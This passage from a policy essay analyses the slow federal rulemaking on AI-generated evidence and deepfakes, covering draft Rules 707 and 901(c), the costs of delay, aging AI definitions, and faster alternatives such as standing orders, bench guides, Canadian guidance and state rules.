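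Some may worry that publishing the draft would signal a coming rule, but the committee could have explained that it did not. A better objection is that comments go stale. If the technology changed so much that the draft needed rewriting, the committee would have to publish it again and would have saved no time. On balance, publishing looks like the better choice if the committee expects to need the rule, but several members do not expect that.

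### What the delay is good for

Public comment clearly improved Rule 707. The redraft's definition and its notice clause both answer complaints from commenters.

Utah's Legislature started from the same federal text and enacted its own version 23 days after a member introduced it. Given a few months to comment, the state's lawyers would probably have caught the mismatch with Utah's rule on human experts. But unlike defendants in federal court, defendants in Utah can already invoke a rule on machine output.

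This defense of slowness justifies the six months of public comment much better than the 19 months after the Evidence Committee's final vote. Later reviewers do sometimes see problems the committee missed, though. When the committee drafted an amendment to Rule 611 on letting jurors question witnesses, some Standing Committee members worried that safeguards for the practice would encourage it. Critics of Rule 707 made a very similar complaint about evidence offered without an expert.

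Another argument for patience is that general rules last. Congress enacted Rule 901(b)(9), on showing that a process or system gives accurate results, in 1975. Judges have since applied it, without needing an amendment, to UPS tracking data and to spreadsheets that AI may have helped make. In its 2024 report, quoted by Law360, the committee said it was writing rules for a field in which "three years is like a lifetime," and it concluded that the rules would have to be general to avoid being obsolete by the time they took effect.

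The committee also acknowledged that such rules might be "too general to be helpful." Rule 901(b)(9), for example, has survived for fifty years partly because it demands so little, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found that federal opinions rarely discuss it.

Rulemakers can also learn by waiting. One committee member wanted to write a deepfake rule only once members were "armed with real-world examples," which looks achievable given the 2026 rulings.

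It looks less achievable for machine output because so few of the rulings are in writing. Bloomberg Law suggested that the wait may reveal whether the problem is big enough to justify Rule 707, but that will happen only if somebody investigates, for instance with a survey like the one on deepfakes.

In May 2026, Shapiro, for the Justice Department, made a different argument for waiting. She said AI might change unpredictably over the next two years as people who build generators race against people who build detectors, and she urged the committee to let the technology develop. This will be just as true in 2028 and 2030, so treating it as a reason to wait would mean never writing a rule. It is a better argument for writing rules that do not depend on the state of the technology.

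### What the delay costs

Slow rulemaking harms people whose cases come up before a new rule takes effect, because a rule that takes effect in 2029, for example, will not reopen a conviction from 2027.

The Federal Judicial Center's survey implies about 30 deepfake challenges a year in federal court in 2024 and 2025, and perhaps fewer. At that rate, there would be about 90 more in the three years before December 2029. Most would come out the same way under draft Rule 901(c), because it raises the standard only when the challenger has real evidence of fabrication. By this rough estimate, waiting would change the outcome of a handful of cases, though it could do great harm to the people in them.

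The rate may not stay the same. If it doubled every year from 30 challenges in 2025, there would be about 840 in those three years. The few rulings since the survey closed are consistent with growth but far too few to measure it. Repeating the survey each January would show whether the rate is steady or growing, and would give the committee a better basis than members' impressions for deciding when to release its draft.

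Federal delay probably does more harm in the states. Furman observed in May 2026 that deepfakes may turn up more in state courts, for example in family cases, and that states use the federal rules as a model. A federal delay can therefore delay the states too. Utah's committee, for example, is holding its own Rule 901 until the federal committee acts.

Vermont gives an idea of how much time copying a federal rule can add. The state can move quickly once it has decided. Its supreme court adopted an amendment on February 10, 2026, and made it effective on July 1, according to the Vermont Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *Spring 2026 Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). But the same agenda shows that the committee was still discussing a Rule 107 on illustrative aids, such as charts that help a jury follow testimony, though the federal version took effect in December 2024.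 At the same pace, Vermont would still be discussing a copy of Rule 901(c) in the spring of 2031.

Delfino, the law professor who wanted judges to decide authenticity, predicted in May 2024 that judges would go without new tools for at least three to five years. The earliest that either rule could take effect is now more than five years after her prediction.

### Definitions that age

Both drafts depend on definitions of AI taken from other sources. The definition of generative AI in Rule 901(c) comes from Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. About sixteen months later, the explanatory note in Furman's report still cited the order as the source and did not mention the revocation.

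The order's revocation would not change the rule's legal effect, but it weakens the reason for borrowing the order's definition. When a member said he could not tell from the definition what it was meant to cover, Capra defended it as language "already in the law," though the order had by then been out of force for more than a year. A judge who shared the member's confusion would get little help from the order's history, because it lasted less than fifteen months and agencies and courts had hardly any time to settle what its terms meant.

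The redraft of Rule 707 took its definition from the 2020 act on the government's AI research, which is a safer source. The note suggests that judges look at the rest of the act. But the rule copies the statute's words, which would be nearly nine years old by December 2029, instead of referring to whatever definition the statute currently provides. If Congress updated its definition in 2028, the rule would keep the old one until the committee went through the whole rulemaking process again.

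Furman raised the option of extending the deepfake rule to every claim that an item is fake, however it was made, so that the committee would have nothing to define. Judge Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, also wondered why only AI fakes should get the special procedure. Capra was reluctant because a broader rule would change the law in settled areas, such as the authentication of social media posts, and because the higher standard was justified only by the unusual difficulty of detecting AI fakes.

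Capra is right that the committee would be changing more law than it has studied. But under the broader version, the landlord in the harassment case would not have to show that a forger used AI. Forgery is also a much older idea than generative AI and will not need redefining. Louisiana's act already takes the broader approach.

Rule 707 shows the same pattern. The committee has changed its name for the technology several times, but it has kept the condition that the evidence would need an expert if a person gave it. That condition describes what the software does and has not needed updating.

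### Quicker instruments

In May 2026, a committee member wondered whether judges could apply the two steps of Rule 901(c) without an amendment, and another answered that the sufficiency standard prevented it. The same limit applies to guidance and standing orders, which have to work within the existing rules. They can improve how courts handle a dispute, for instance by requiring early notice or production of the original file, but they cannot raise the standard of proof.

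**Standing orders** are the fastest, since individual judges can issue them for their own cases. Some judges already have them for AI, but they mostly concern lawyers' use of chatbots to write filings. The federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia has none on AI, and Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema confirmed in June that the court's Alexandria division did not plan any. She still expected to sanction lawyers who cite nonexistent cases. Baker Botts advised lawyers there to raise questions about AI evidence at ordinary pretrial planning conferences.

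Judges disagree about how useful the orders are. Three discussed the question at a conference held by the legal software company Everlaw, and *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an account of that discussion, favors practical safeguards over blanket bans. For deepfakes, an order requiring parties to preserve the original file and raise any challenge by a certain date would help both the landlord and the tenant, but lawyers would face different requirements in different courtrooms.

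Bench guides give every judge the same advice. After Standing Committee members objected to the amendment on jurors' questions and it failed, Capra suggested sending the draft to the Federal Judicial Center, which put the safeguards into its *Benchbook for United States District Courts*. He considered this a very good result, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report.

The committee could do the same with much of its AI work. Capra's list of facts that might point to fabrication, and the redraft's questions about training data and independent testing, would fit easily into a bench guide, where they would be easier to update than in a committee note. But a judge could ignore the advice, and a lawyer could not appeal on that ground.

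National guidance in Canada goes further in this direction. On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released a guide to evaluating digital evidence. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) describes the guide's checklists for acknowledged AI-generated evidence, unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, and indirect AI evidence. The guide therefore covers both problems the US committee has been working on. The council released it alongside the second edition of its guidelines on judges' own use of AI, about two years after the first edition in 2024.

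Lee, a Canadian lawyer, emphasizes that the guide to digital evidence creates no new law and binds no court. It explains how existing principles apply to fakes. That may be enough in Canada, where judges developed much of the law of evidence and can adapt it. In the United States, Rule 901(a) sets the sufficiency standard, and a guide could not change it. It is too early to know whether Canadian judges will use the checklists. Mach reports that several courts credit the 2024 guidelines with shaping their approach to generative AI, but those guidelines covered how judges use the tools.

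Canada is also going beyond guidance. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in early November that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready that month. The rules cover only civil cases, so criminal cases would still depend on the general law.

Congress could enact either draft by statute as quickly as it wanted, although in May 2026 the rules committees' staff knew of no pending bill that would directly affect the evidence rules. A draft enacted quickly would miss the careful reading that proposals get during public comment, and mistakes in a statute are at least as hard to correct as mistakes in a rule.

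| Instrument | Speed | Force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's standing order | As soon as the judge signs it | Binding, within existing rules | One judge's cases |
| Federal bench guide | Whenever the Center revises it | Advice | Federal trial judges |
| Canadian Judicial Council guidance | About two years between editions | Advice | Canada's federally appointed judges |
| State court rule | Under five months from adoption to effect in Vermont | Binding | One state |
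| State legislation | 23 days from introduction in Utah | Binding | One state |
| Federal rule | About 28 months from publication | Binding | Federal courts, and a model for states |
| Act of Congress | No minimum | Binding | Federal courts |

On November 24, 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent committee on AI with 18 members, who can be reappointed for three-year terms. They include judges, law teachers and people who work at legal technology companies. The committee will monitor new technologies and report regularly to the court. The announcement is about how courts use AI and does not mention evidence. Still, the committee's design contrasts with that of the federal Evidence Committee, which has no technical members and has learned about AI from occasional panels of guests.

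### What carries over to other AI rules

Courts are a rather unusual setting for AI rulemaking. Judges already had working rules before AI arrived, so a decision to wait left the old law in place. Most mistakes also affect one case at a time, and an appeals court can correct some of them, as the Arizona court did with the AI avatar at sentencing. The committee's experience therefore doesn't show how to handle risks that could do great damage all at once, or fields where no law applies while rulemakers deliberate.

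Some of it still applies within those limits. Drafting rules in advance helps less than one would expect, because drafting is quick. The committee wrote the first Rule 707 in six months, and the rest of the time went to reaching agreement and to a review schedule that is the same however urgent the problem is. A rulemaking body would be better prepared for a sudden problem if it also completed the consultation in advance, or arranged beforehand for a shorter review.

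The committee could also have gathered evidence much sooner. When the Center surveyed judges in January 2026, the members had been discussing deepfakes for more than two years and had already published a rule on machine output. If they had commissioned a first survey in 2024, they could now compare two sets of answers and learn something about the trend.

Finally, it matters whether a rule describes a technology or a function. Recent scholars of AI evidence mostly recommend using existing tests for new purposes, as Wang, Cerrone and Sevier do with the preponderance standard and Bellin does with the hearsay rule. Bellin's proposal, however, would again require a definition of AI.

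The redraft of Rule 707 shows that limiting a rule to a named technology can have a drawback. The published version might have let the committee repeal Rule 901(b)(9), which covers every process or system, but the redraft cannot replace that rule because it covers only AI.
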